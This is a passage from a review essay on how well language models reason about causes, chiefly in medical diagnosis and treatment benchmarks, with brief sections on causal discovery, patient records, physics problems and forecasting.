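For the last column, GPT-4o wrote out the causal graph of the story and a program read the answer from it. This also removed most of the difficulty with effects that came first. GPT-4o could therefore extract the information from the story even when it didn't use that information in its direct answers. But the benefit disappeared when the researchers gave GPT-4o both the story and the graph and asked it to answer.

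The extracted graph also makes the question easier. These stories are simple chains, where each event counts as a cause of all the later ones, so the model only has to list the events in order. It never has to explicitly affirm an unlikely link. Extracting the graph did not help much in stories with branching causes.

Some of the original sentences also fit together poorly. One story says that fatigue causes accidents in mines and factories, then continues with "These accidents are the leading cause of injury" among people aged 1 to 34. That range includes toddlers, who don't work in mines or factories, so a careful reader might well refuse to connect the two sentences. The newly written stories are therefore better evidence that prior knowledge misleads the model.

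Yamin and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, and stronger models have since replaced all three. GPT-6-Luna's trouble with flashbacks shows that the order in which events are told can still mislead a newer model, though that test covered only reasoning about time.

### Why an earlier event need not be a cause

In the chains that Yamin and colleagues used, events can be told out of order, but each cause still happens before its effect. A model could therefore answer correctly by working out which event happened first and assuming that it caused the other.

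That assumption is often wrong. Suppose half the people in a town catch a virus at the weekend. Of those infected, 80 per cent have a sore throat on Monday and, independently, 80 per cent have a cough on Wednesday. Among the others, both figures are 20 per cent. Of everyone with a sore throat on Monday, 80 per cent have the virus, so the share who cough on Wednesday is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

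The share among people without a sore throat is 0.32. The sore throat comes first and predicts the cough well, but if a lozenge prevented every sore throat, half the town would still cough.

Someone who knows who is infected can discover this from observations. Among infected people, 80 per cent cough whether or not they had a sore throat, so

P(cough | sore throat, virus) = P(cough | virus)

Causal discovery methods look for independence patterns like this. Time order makes these patterns more informative. For example, it can distinguish the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ from the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃. If V₁ happened before V₂, the fork is impossible because V₂ would have to affect the past. But time order can't reveal a missing common cause. If nobody recorded the infections, the same method would wrongly conclude that sore throats cause coughs.

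### Learning dependencies from ordered text

In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) investigated whether language models can learn the independence patterns that such methods need. They proved that existing methods can recover a unique causal model of how tokens depend on earlier tokens, if the order is known and the usual assumptions of causal discovery hold. They then trained transformers on artificial sequences from mixtures of Markov chains. Each token in a Markov chain depends only on the one before it, and a mixture combines sequences from several chains with different probabilities.

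In such data, two sequences are equally likely if they start with the same token and contain the same steps equally often. For example, AABAB and ABAAB both start with A and contain one step from A to A, two from A to B and one from B to A. A network that had only memorised common sequences would not necessarily treat them as equally likely. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found that transformers learned this property and the independencies, but did so by learning which outcomes were more probable, not the exact probabilities. Such a ranking can show that one token makes another more likely, but not by how much.

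Other work also suggests that transformers can learn how later parts of a sequence depend on earlier ones. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* studies sequences with randomly chosen dependencies, so a transformer has to infer from the prompt which earlier token each token depends on. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) reports that, under certain assumptions, transformers trained to forecast series of measurements reveal which earlier values affect later ones.

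Measurements are recorded in the order in which things happened. Text can describe events out of order, and in the experiments with tokens, "causal structure" means how one token depends on earlier ones. In the story that opens with the fundraiser, the words about the fundraiser help predict the later words about the wine tasting, but the tasting caused the fundraiser. A network could learn every dependency between the words correctly and still have cause and effect backwards.

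## Whether medical answers follow the patient's evidence

Doctors usually reason from effect to cause, starting with a patient's symptoms and working back to a disease that would produce them. Several diseases tend to fit at first, so the doctor looks for findings that distinguish between them.

A high examination score doesn't show that a model's answers follow the patient's evidence. For example, a young man with sudden chest pain, breathlessness and a previous collapsed lung fits the textbook description of another collapsed lung. A model that has learned this description can name the disease without weighing the findings. Its answer will be right for patients who fit the description, but may be wrong when one finding differs.

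Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, relate this to George Miller's 1990 scale of clinical skill. A doctor first knows the facts, then knows how to apply them, then does so in a simulation, and finally with real patients. Written examinations mostly test the first two levels. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built a test from hospital data and found that models did much worse on its clinical decisions than on examination questions.

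To find out whether models weigh the findings, researchers change something in a question and compare the answers. The correct response depends on what they change:

| Change | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A finding that decides between two diseases | Change the diagnosis |
| "None of the other answers" replaces the right option | Reject the options that remain |
| A detail with no bearing on the question | Keep the answer |
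| A poison or household object replaces the treatment in a trial report | Say what the report claims, and warn that it is implausible |

### One changed finding

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 17 systems on 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In one pair, both patients are 22-year-old male smokers with sudden, knife-like chest pain, breathlessness, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. Both have a relative who had a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The first patient has had one himself, and the right diagnosis is another pneumothorax. The second has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The clot can break off and block an artery in the lung, so the right diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism. The language model in this example diagnosed a pneumothorax in both patients.

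How much the new finding should matter follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of embolism after the finding = odds before × (frequency of the finding with embolism / frequency with pneumothorax)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the findings the two men share make pneumothorax four times as likely as embolism, and that a past thrombosis is 20 times as common in patients with an embolism as in those with a pneumothorax. The odds of embolism are then 1/4 × 20, or 5 to 1, a probability of 83 per cent. If a past thrombosis were only three times as common, the odds would be 3 to 4 and pneumothorax would still be the better guess. So a pair is a fair test only if the changed finding is strong enough to reverse the diagnosis. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96 per cent of them.

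These are the results for some of the models, in per cent. The last two columns cover only pairs where the model got the original case right:

| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Changed case right | Original diagnosis repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 29 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 20 | 61 |
| Kimi K2 | 47.8 | 12.5 | 26 | 47 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0 | 7.2 | 16 | 66 |
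| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2 | 11.3 | 27 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 29 | 43 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 40.9 | 11.7 | 29 | 54 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more likely to stick to a familiar diagnosis. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did equally well on changed cases whose originals they had diagnosed correctly. When they got a changed case wrong, GPT-5 was more likely than Claude to repeat the original diagnosis, while Claude more often named a third disease.

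The scores on the original cases are also low, probably because of how Chen and colleagues chose those cases. They started with synthetic patients from a public dataset and kept those for whom the dataset's probabilities for the right diagnosis and the main rival differed by less than half a percentage point. If those probabilities take account of all the findings, the original cases have no clear answer, and even an ideal diagnostician would often choose the rival. The selection can't explain the results on the changed cases, because the new finding in those cases favours the rival. A model that weighed the evidence should have scored higher on them than on the originals.

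Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 to build the test, keeping a pair only if at least two of the three agreed that the changed case pointed to the new diagnosis. The models could therefore often recognise the right diagnosis when it was proposed, but they rarely reached it on their own. In more than a third of GPT-5's errors, its written reasoning never mentioned the decisive finding.

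Qwen3-32B did better with a more structured procedure. Chen and colleagues had it list the patient's findings, link each one to the candidate diseases in a graph, and count any missing expected finding against a disease. The share of pairs in which it got both cases right rose from 12 to 20 per cent. That share reached 24 per cent when the system could also consult lessons from 853 other cases, though some of the further gain may come from learning how this dataset assigns diagnoses.

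### The same method with newer models

In *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children. Clinicians wrote every case in the patient's or parent's own words. GPT-5.4 got 77.4 per cent of the original cases right and both cases right in 57.6 per cent of pairs. On the same two measures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.0 and 60.8 per cent, and Kimi K2.5 scored 76.0 and 45.6 per cent.

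Some gap between the two scores is expected, because a model that makes mistakes will get two cases right less often than one. Adewuyi and colleagues instead regard the gap as a sign that models fail to revise their first diagnosis. If a model had a 77.4 per cent chance of getting each case right and its errors were independent, it would get both right 59.9 per cent of the time, which is close to GPT-5.4's score. The other two models fell further below this benchmark, perhaps because the changed cases were harder.

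GPT-4o, with access to reference texts, got 61 per cent of the changed cases right when it had got the original right, and 58 per cent when it had got the original wrong. If the main problem were that it repeated its original diagnosis, it should have done worse when it had got the original right. Many of its errors were probably ordinary mistakes on difficult cases. Researchers could separate the two kinds of error by adding a third version of each case, with an equally small change that leaves the diagnosis the same.

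The published "trap rates" of MedEinst and MamaBench are not comparable, because MedEinst counts only changed cases where the model repeats the original diagnosis, while MamaBench counts every wrong answer. If MedEinst also counted every wrong answer, GPT-5's rate would be 71 per cent instead of 52, compared with GPT-5.4's 26 per cent on MamaBench. GPT-5.4 may be better at avoiding these errors, but the two benchmarks' cases differ too much to be sure, and there seem to be no published MedEinst results for newer models.

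Giving a model medical references doesn't necessarily help, because the two cases in a pair are so alike that an ordinary search returns almost the same texts for both. When Adewuyi and colleagues made the search cover each finding separately and told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to account for all the findings, the model got both cases right in 65.0 per cent of pairs, about four percentage points more than before.

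### Removing the right option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93 per cent on the original questions to 84 per cent on the altered ones, o3-mini's from 96 to 79, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81 to 43. Accuracy fell by 26 to 37 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but the article's text and table are inconsistent about which of these models had which result.

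Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should keep its score. But removing the correct option changes the task slightly. In one example, the correct answer was "Reassurance". A doctor who would reassure the patient can easily pick that option from a list. Without it, she has to decide that every other option is wrong and not just second best, although people normally learn from exam questions to pick the best option available.

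Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested for the same difficulty in mathematics, where the right answer is not a matter of judgement. They removed the right option, allowed the models to abstain, and deducted points for a wrong choice. Even on questions that a model had previously answered correctly in every run, GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19 per cent. Since these models could usually solve the problems, at least some of the failures must come from the unfamiliar format.

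Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31 per cent of the time when the prompt only described the penalty, and 9 per cent when it also told the model to abstain if no option was valid. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect. Bedi and colleagues' result therefore reflects both weak clinical reasoning and a reluctance to reject every option. The two reasoning models' smaller drops in accuracy fit either explanation, because working out an answer first makes it easier to notice that it is missing from the list.

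Clearer evidence shows that models take hints from the answer options. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that when models were given questions about medical images without the images, GPT-5 still chose the right option 37.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score fell to 20.0 per cent, the same as guessing, so it had apparently been using how the original options related to the question. In another test, "Unknown" replaced one wrong option and was the proper response, since nobody could answer without the image. Yet the models chose the original correct answer more often, raising their scores by five to eight points, which suggests that they ruled out "Unknown" and chose among the remaining options.

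The models Bedi and colleagues tested all date from 2024 and early 2025. Kim and Jung's results show that newer models still have trouble rejecting every option in a list, but they don't show how much clinical accuracy those models would lose.

### Details that should make no difference

A model that follows the evidence should also give the same answer when a change to the question adds no evidence. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 MedQA questions, using six combinations of race and sex. They tested six models, including GPT-4o mini, MiniMax M2.5 and MedGemma 27B. The answer differed from the one given without the phrase in 20.3 per cent of 5,400 comparisons.

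Many of these changes may have nothing to do with race or sex. The phrase often gave an age of 45 regardless of the age in the question, so one question described a 45-year-old white man and then a 25-year-old woman with double vision. A sensible reader would ask which patient was meant. Age and sex are also evidence in many diagnoses, so changing them can rightly change the answer.

The models' settings also let their answers vary between runs, so a model could change its answer by chance and appear to react to the added phrase. OpenBioLLM 8B, which got only 55 per cent of the original questions right, changed its answer most often. The study lacks a comparison with how often each model changed its answer when nothing was added. The published rates for the six models also average 36 per cent, which doesn't match the overall figure of 20.3. The study gives reason to test models for this problem,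 but its estimate of how often the problem occurs is poor.

In a second test, the models had to find the decisive detail themselves. Each one received a question and a different answer, and had to make the smallest realistic change to the patient that would make the new answer right. One question asked for a dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, for a patient weighing 50 kg:

60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units

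When the new answer was 3,000 units, MedGemma correctly changed the patient's weight to 100 kg. In a question about bowel disease, GPT-4o mini changed the patient from a man to a woman, which did not change the answer.

Only 25 per cent of the 900 attempts succeeded. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 82 per cent of the original questions correctly but succeeded at this task only 10 per cent of the time. MedGemma's rates were 87 and 63 per cent. Choosing an answer and knowing what would change it are evidently different skills. But the researchers always used the first alternative option as the new answer, and no small change can make some options correct. For example, a target of 30 units in the heparin question would have required a patient weighing one kilogram. Language models also judged whether the changes were realistic, and no clinician checked them.

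### Evidence that should prompt doubt

Following the evidence can be unsafe. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models reports of randomised trials and asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with a treatment relative to its comparator. They then replaced the treatment's name throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a ladder, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas.

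A model should treat each kind of replacement differently. An invented word could be the name of a new drug, so the trials are the best evidence available. An unrelated treatment calls for some caution. If the replacement is a ladder or mustard gas, the model should treat the reports as suspect. It can still state the reported findings, since the question is about what follows from "these studies", but it should add a warning.

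The models, which included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-405B, mostly treated all four kinds of report alike. They answered "uncertain" more often without any reports, so they could tell to some extent which treatments were implausible, but adding the reports largely removed this uncertainty. Even when the models were instructed to be sceptical, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was on average at most 13 percentage points higher than its rate for the real treatments.

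Some models identified the problem in their written reasoning but explained it away. One wrote that a SIM card might be a flat, absorbable material. Mo and colleagues also examined a model's activations when "toaster" replaced the treatment in a report. Information about toasters affected the activations when the word first appeared, but the effect faded as the model processed the rest of the report.

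Models may tend to follow whatever most of the text supports, which would explain two results that seem to conflict. In MedEinst, models keep a familiar diagnosis despite the patient's history, while in this experiment they abandon common sense because of a document. In the chest-pain case, the symptoms and the family history all suggest a pneumothorax, and only one line suggests an embolism. In the altered trial report, every sentence treats the toaster as a therapy. If this explanation is right, mentioning the thrombosis several times should improve the diagnosis, even though repetition adds no evidence.

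The two risks also call for different remedies, because training a model to stick closely to the documents it receives may reduce invented claims but could also make it more likely to accept a bad document. Mo and colleagues do not say exactly when a model should follow a document and when it should reject it. The models they tested are no longer the newest. Medical training did not seem to help, since HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical version of a Qwen model, was no more sensitive to the replacements than the general models.

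### A diagnosis the model had not named

A correct answer does not show whether the model considered a disease or only produced words that often follow the symptoms. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, looked for signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku considered a disease before answering. They gave it the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances.

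Disturbed vision is a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt didn't contain the word "pre-eclampsia". To see how the model reached its question about vision, the researchers built a more readable approximation of the network out of "features", patterns of activation that often correspond to a concept. Features for pregnancy and high blood pressure activated features for pre-eclampsia, and these activated features for other symptoms of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were active at the same time.

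The researchers then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in Claude itself. The features for the related symptoms became inactive, and the model instead asked whether the woman had lost her appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder disorders it had also represented. The unnamed diagnosis therefore affected what the model asked next. This counts against the simplest account, that the model goes straight from the words in the prompt to a familiar reply.

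It is harder to say whether the model weighed the findings correctly. Pregnancy contributed far more to the pre-eclampsia features than anything else, and this was a textbook case, so a strong learned association would produce the same result. In another case, a man had worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model's follow-up question was about chest pain, which helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. But Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was with each disease. They also report that several rough rules seem to operate at once, some less medically sound than others.

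The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The model it was used on dates from October 2024. Applying such a method to the two chest-pain cases could show whether the past thrombosis activated features for embolism. If it didn't, the model would have missed the finding's meaning. If it did, the model would have considered embolism but given more weight to the family history. The written reasoning can't settle this, because it doesn't always match what the network computes.

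### Diagnosis in stages

Real patients don't arrive with a complete list of findings. An April 2026 study by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standard cases. The models received each case in stages, and medical students scored their answers at each stage against a reference manual. According to Technology Networks, all the models named the right disease more than 90 per cent of the time once they had all the information, but did poorly when they had to list the possibilities early on.

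We would expect this difference from a system that recognises complete cases better than it reasons about partial ones. Scoring may also explain part of it, because a list of possible diseases can be incomplete in many ways, while a final diagnosis is a single answer.

The best recent result, published in *Science* in October 2026, comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO. The system correctly diagnosed about 83 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 36 per cent for doctors who were allowed to look things up. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, notes that the doctors were general physicians. In practice many of these patients would have seen specialists, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the system would do against a hospital team.

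The Chinese news article *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (凤凰网, 2026) describes MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises it as results come in. The second picks up to three tests per round, preferring those that would help distinguish between the listed diseases. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth monitors cost, and the fifth checks the work.

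One patient in the test had suffered months of falls, weak legs and easy bruising, along with bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disorders, which could have explained the weak legs but not the gums. It ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation that combined several factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit. It proposed scurvy, which results from a lack of vitamin C, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis.

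When the researchers reviewed some of the cases, they found that GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, sometimes held on to their first idea. MedEinst was designed to detect this problem, which appeared here in cases based on real patients. MAI-DxO's result suggests that a model can often overcome it when the procedure includes arguing against the leading diagnosis. However, the cases came from published records, some of which the underlying model may have read in training, and a simulation returns clear answers to every question and test. Microsoft plans a trial with real patients at an American medical centre. Running MAI-DxO on paired cases would be cheaper and would show whether the third doctor's role makes it notice a single changed finding.

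## Treatment effects, patient histories and other expert work

A doctor making a diagnosis works out what is already true of a patient, and reliable associations can be enough for that. But choosing a treatment is a question about intervention, because she has to compare what would happen if the patient took a drug with what would happen if he didn't. As in the earlier hospital example, a drug that doctors give mostly to the sickest patients can have poor results in the records and still be the better choice.

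Statisticians often deal with this by comparing similar patients, for instance severe cases with other severe cases. But restricting the data can also create a false association. Suppose that two unrelated diseases, A and B, each affect 10 per cent of people, and that a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them. Among inpatients with B, 10 per cent also have A. Among inpatients without B, all have A, because otherwise they would not be in hospital. Someone who studied only the hospital's records might conclude that B protects against A, an error known as Berkson's paradox. It arises because admission is a common effect of both diseases. An analyst therefore needs the causal graph to know whether a variable is a confounder, which should be adjusted for, or a common effect, which should not.

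### Statistical traps in health data

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, tested ten models on 15 kinds of trap, using simulated datasets of more than 500 cases each. In one dataset, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old, because age affects who gets the drug and who recovers. The models either answered directly from the raw data or first wrote code to analyse it. GPT-4o then marked their answers against a list of points that a good answer should make. These are the average marks of the five best models, in per cent:

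| Model | All traps, direct | All traps, with code | Confounding and selection, direct | Confounding and selection, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 41.4 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4 | 36.1 | 25.9 | 38.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 18.7 | 32.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 17.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 | 20.1 | 37.2 |

Code helped most with confounding and selection, which suggests that some of the failures came from arithmetic errors. Few people could calculate recovery rates just by reading 500 rows of data either.

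Hints also made a large difference. The easiest version of each question about the drug named the confounder and asked whether the overall figures were misleading, while the hardest asked only whether the drug affects recovery. Across all the traps, o4-mini's score fell from 61 per cent on the easiest versions to 18 per cent on the hardest when it answered directly, and from 57 to 33 per cent with code. The marking exaggerates this drop. A model that adjusted for age and correctly advised against the drug could still lose marks on the hardest version for not saying that the overall figures were misleading, even though the question didn't ask about them. But people who need help with such data often won't know which hints to give.

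In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink's effect on health, and changed only the drink's name and whether the data showed benefit or harm. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial whenever its name was "HealthPlus" and harmful whenever it was "UltraSugar". Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four cases, so its answer depended on neither the name nor the data. Each model was right in two of the four cases.

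All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

### Where the causal graph comes from

If the data can't supply the causal graph, a model has to get it from what it has read. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, tested this with the Asia network, a textbook causal graph from 1988 that connects travel, smoking, lung diseases and symptoms. For each pair of its eight variables, six models estimated the probability that one directly causes the other and, separately, the probability that it does not. The researchers counted inconsistent or borderline answers as "uncertain" and scored the models with adjusted versions of precision and recall:

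P_adj = TP / (TP + FP + α·UN)

R_adj = TP / (TP + FN + β·UE)

TP is the number of links a model correctly asserts, FP the number it wrongly asserts, and FN the number it wrongly denies. UN and UE are the numbers of "uncertain" answers about absent and real links, and α and β set the penalties for them. If a model asserts six of a graph's ten links and is uncertain about the other four, its recall is 1 when β is 0 and 0.6 when β is 1.

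Patel and colleagues report that scores are highest when uncertainty carries no penalty, which follows from the formulas because a penalty can only increase the denominator. The size of the drop is more informative. At the maximum penalties, the combined score fell by 0.44 for gpt-oss-20b and by about 0.29 for GPT-4o, while GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to a perfect score.

The weaker models tended to include too many links. Several added a direct link from smoking to breathlessness, although in the descriptions smoking acts through disease. Such an error could affect treatment decisions. If smoking causes breathlessness only through bronchitis, curing the bronchitis will stop that effect, but if there is also a direct link, smoking will still cause breathlessness after the bronchitis is cured.

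GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 0.29 when it received only the variables' names to 0.84 with the fullest descriptions. Those descriptions included causal hints that revealed part of the graph, so much of the improvement may reflect reading comprehension. GPT-5.2's score was near-perfect, but none of the models received patient data, and GPT-5.2 may have recognised a famous example. Its score is weak evidence about how it would do with unfamiliar variables from a hospital.

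### Tying answers to cited evidence

Developers can also put the causal graph in the prompt. Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed (2026), in *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph*, built a graph of 257 statements about heart disease and its treatment. Each statement has its own identifier and can link to the studies or guidelines that support it. One chain says that a type of blood-pressure drug blocks an enzyme, that this enzyme is part of a hormone system, that the system affects blood pressure, and that lower blood pressure means fewer heart attacks and strokes. GPT-5.4 had to choose treatments in 80 invented scenarios, with four kinds of prompt:

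| Context in the prompt | Expected treatment chosen | F1 for causal links | Evidence cited correctly | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | – | – | – |
| Facts and sources | 87.3% | 0.58 | 70.5% | 25.9% |
| Causal chains | 80.8% | 0.81 | 67.9% | 19.2% |
| Both | 88.6% | 0.84 | 73.8% | 11.4% |

GPT-5.4's choices scored lower with the graph, mostly because of how they were scored. Ten scenarios were designed to lack the evidence for a firm recommendation. With the graph, GPT-5.4 recognised this every time but never gave the treatment in the answer key, so it scored zero for its choices there. The published percentages imply that with either kind of context it chose the expected treatment in all 70 of the other scenarios that the researchers could score, so its lower total comes entirely from the ten where caution may have been the right response.

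The results in the remaining columns are less impressive than they look. The scenarios and the answer key came from the same graph as the context, and the prompts with causal chains contained the identifiers that counted as correct, so a model could score well by copying them. A true statement also counted as "unsupported" if it was missing from the retrieved part of the graph.

A pilot like this can show that the method works from start to finish and that its metrics measure different things. It can also expose faults in the test, such as how it scores incomplete evidence. Because it used one model, one branch of medicine and no real patients, it can't show that the graph leads to better treatment, and Mumtaz and colleagues don't claim that it does. A useful next step would be to reverse one statement in the graph and see whether the recommendation changes, to test whether the model uses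 the graph or only cites it.

### Whether reading a causal claim helps to recognise it

Most of what a model has read about treatments comes without such a graph. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tests whether a model is better at classifying the claim in a sentence if that sentence was in its training data. The study used 18,366 sentences based on summaries of medical research in the PubMed database, including five paraphrases of each original. Some of the originals were in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and others were too recent to be. The models classified each sentence as stating a direct cause, a cause with reservations, a correlation or no relationship.

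Six models trained on the Pile got between 17 and 25 per cent right, about as good as guessing. Their accuracy on old and new sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Qwen-7B, which was not trained on the Pile, got 33 per cent right but was usually more than 95 per cent confident. Always answering "no relationship" would have been right about 42 per cent of the time.

Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models lack a structured representation of causes, rather than examples of causes. The results, which come from seven small, old models, don't support so strong a conclusion. A model that can't do the task at all can't show a benefit from having seen the sentences in training, and the training text contained the sentences without their categories. The task also tests knowledge of wording more than knowledge of causes, since a word such as "may" can decide the category.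 Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned causal patterns without being able to apply them.

A small classifier trained for this task reached an F1 of 0.97. A similar classifier in *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) found a causal claim in 31 per cent of 81,132 conclusions. Some of these claims may be stronger than their evidence supports, and a language model trained on such papers may learn them.

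### Long patient records

The order of events in a patient's history can rule out a cause. For example, a blood-pressure drug can't explain a high potassium level measured before the patient started taking the drug. *CRAFT* (2026) introduces a test, based on 3,166 clinical reports, in which models must put symptoms in order, often without dates. According to the paper, doctors need this order to monitor treatments and detect side effects.

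Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *ClinTraceBench*, turned the hospital records of 385 patients into conversations covering several visits, then asked four models 6,271 questions about them. They also replaced the full record with shorter versions, as developers often do to save money. These are Claude Sonnet 4.6's percentages of right answers:

| Question | Full record | Timeline | Short summary | Last visit only |
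|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a test on a given date | 84 | 92 | 36 | 12 |
| Trend in a test across visits | 47 | 41 | 34 | 35 |
| Change in a test after treatment | 47 | 49 | 22 | 23 |
| Which treatment the patient had | 95 | 69 | 45 | 37 |
| Recognising that the record does not say | 75 | 44 | 74 | 93 |

Sonnet was good at finding single facts but poor at following trends. With the timeline, it found 92 per cent of individual results but got only 41 per cent of trends right, compared with 30 per cent without any record. Missed results can't fully explain this gap. If its errors were independent, it should have had every result it needed for 85 per cent of trends over two visits and 66 per cent of those over five. The other three models, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored between 26 and 38 per cent on trends with the full record. Newer Claude models have since come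 out.

Shortening the record can also remove evidence a model needs. Wang and colleagues added sentences in which a doctor linked a finding to a diagnosis, then processed the record with two memory systems and a summariser. Models using the output identified at most 5.3 per cent of the added links.

The questions about change after treatment test timing rather than causation. The researchers did not track patients' other medicines, so a fall in blood sugar after one drug might be due to another. *ESL-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by simulating the health records of 100 people over one to five years, with a fixed rule for how each event affects later measurements. AI agents that could query a database answered 48 to 58 per cent of its questions correctly, compared with 30 to 38 per cent for systems that searched a memory of the record. Most of the gap came from questions that required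 comparisons or explanations.

Older tests may have made the problem look easier. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), 55 per cent of the instructions in one test, MedAlign, concern the last quarter of the patient's history, so a model that used only recent entries could do fairly well. A newer test, TIMER-Eval, spreads its questions more evenly across the history. Neither benchmark measures whether a model can tell an entry that adds to an earlier one from an entry that replaces it. For example, a second allergy adds to the first, but a later allergy test that rules out the first replaces the old entry.

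### Physics problems and forecasts

AI systems do far better in some other kinds of expert work. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that might each take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than $3. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The physicists had at first marked several of Astra's 49 correct answers as wrong, but then found that the errors were in their own solutions. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), twelve models scored over 95 per cent on calculations in quantum field theory.

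As far as Chandra and colleagues know, none of the answers to their 50 problems were public at the time. They can't rule out leaks, because some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. But a leaked solution would not explain the cases where Astra was right and the original solution was wrong. One problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Astra made the necessary changes, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas as they were, much as other models repeated a familiar diagnosis after a decisive finding had changed.

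The results are strong evidence that the best models can reason from a known mechanism. They are weaker evidence about whether the models can find an unknown one, because most of the problems require applying established methods to a new case. Without web access, Astra still solved 46 problems, which suggests that it had memorised much of the theory it needed. The one problem that no system solved required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, which is the closest of the 50 to inferring a mechanism from observations. But its wording was slightly imprecise, and one problem is too few to support a conclusion. Chandra and colleagues add that physicists must also build theories and choose worthwhile questions before they can calculate anything.

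AI systems have also done well at forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and the remaining difference is well within chance. But four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a different set of questions.

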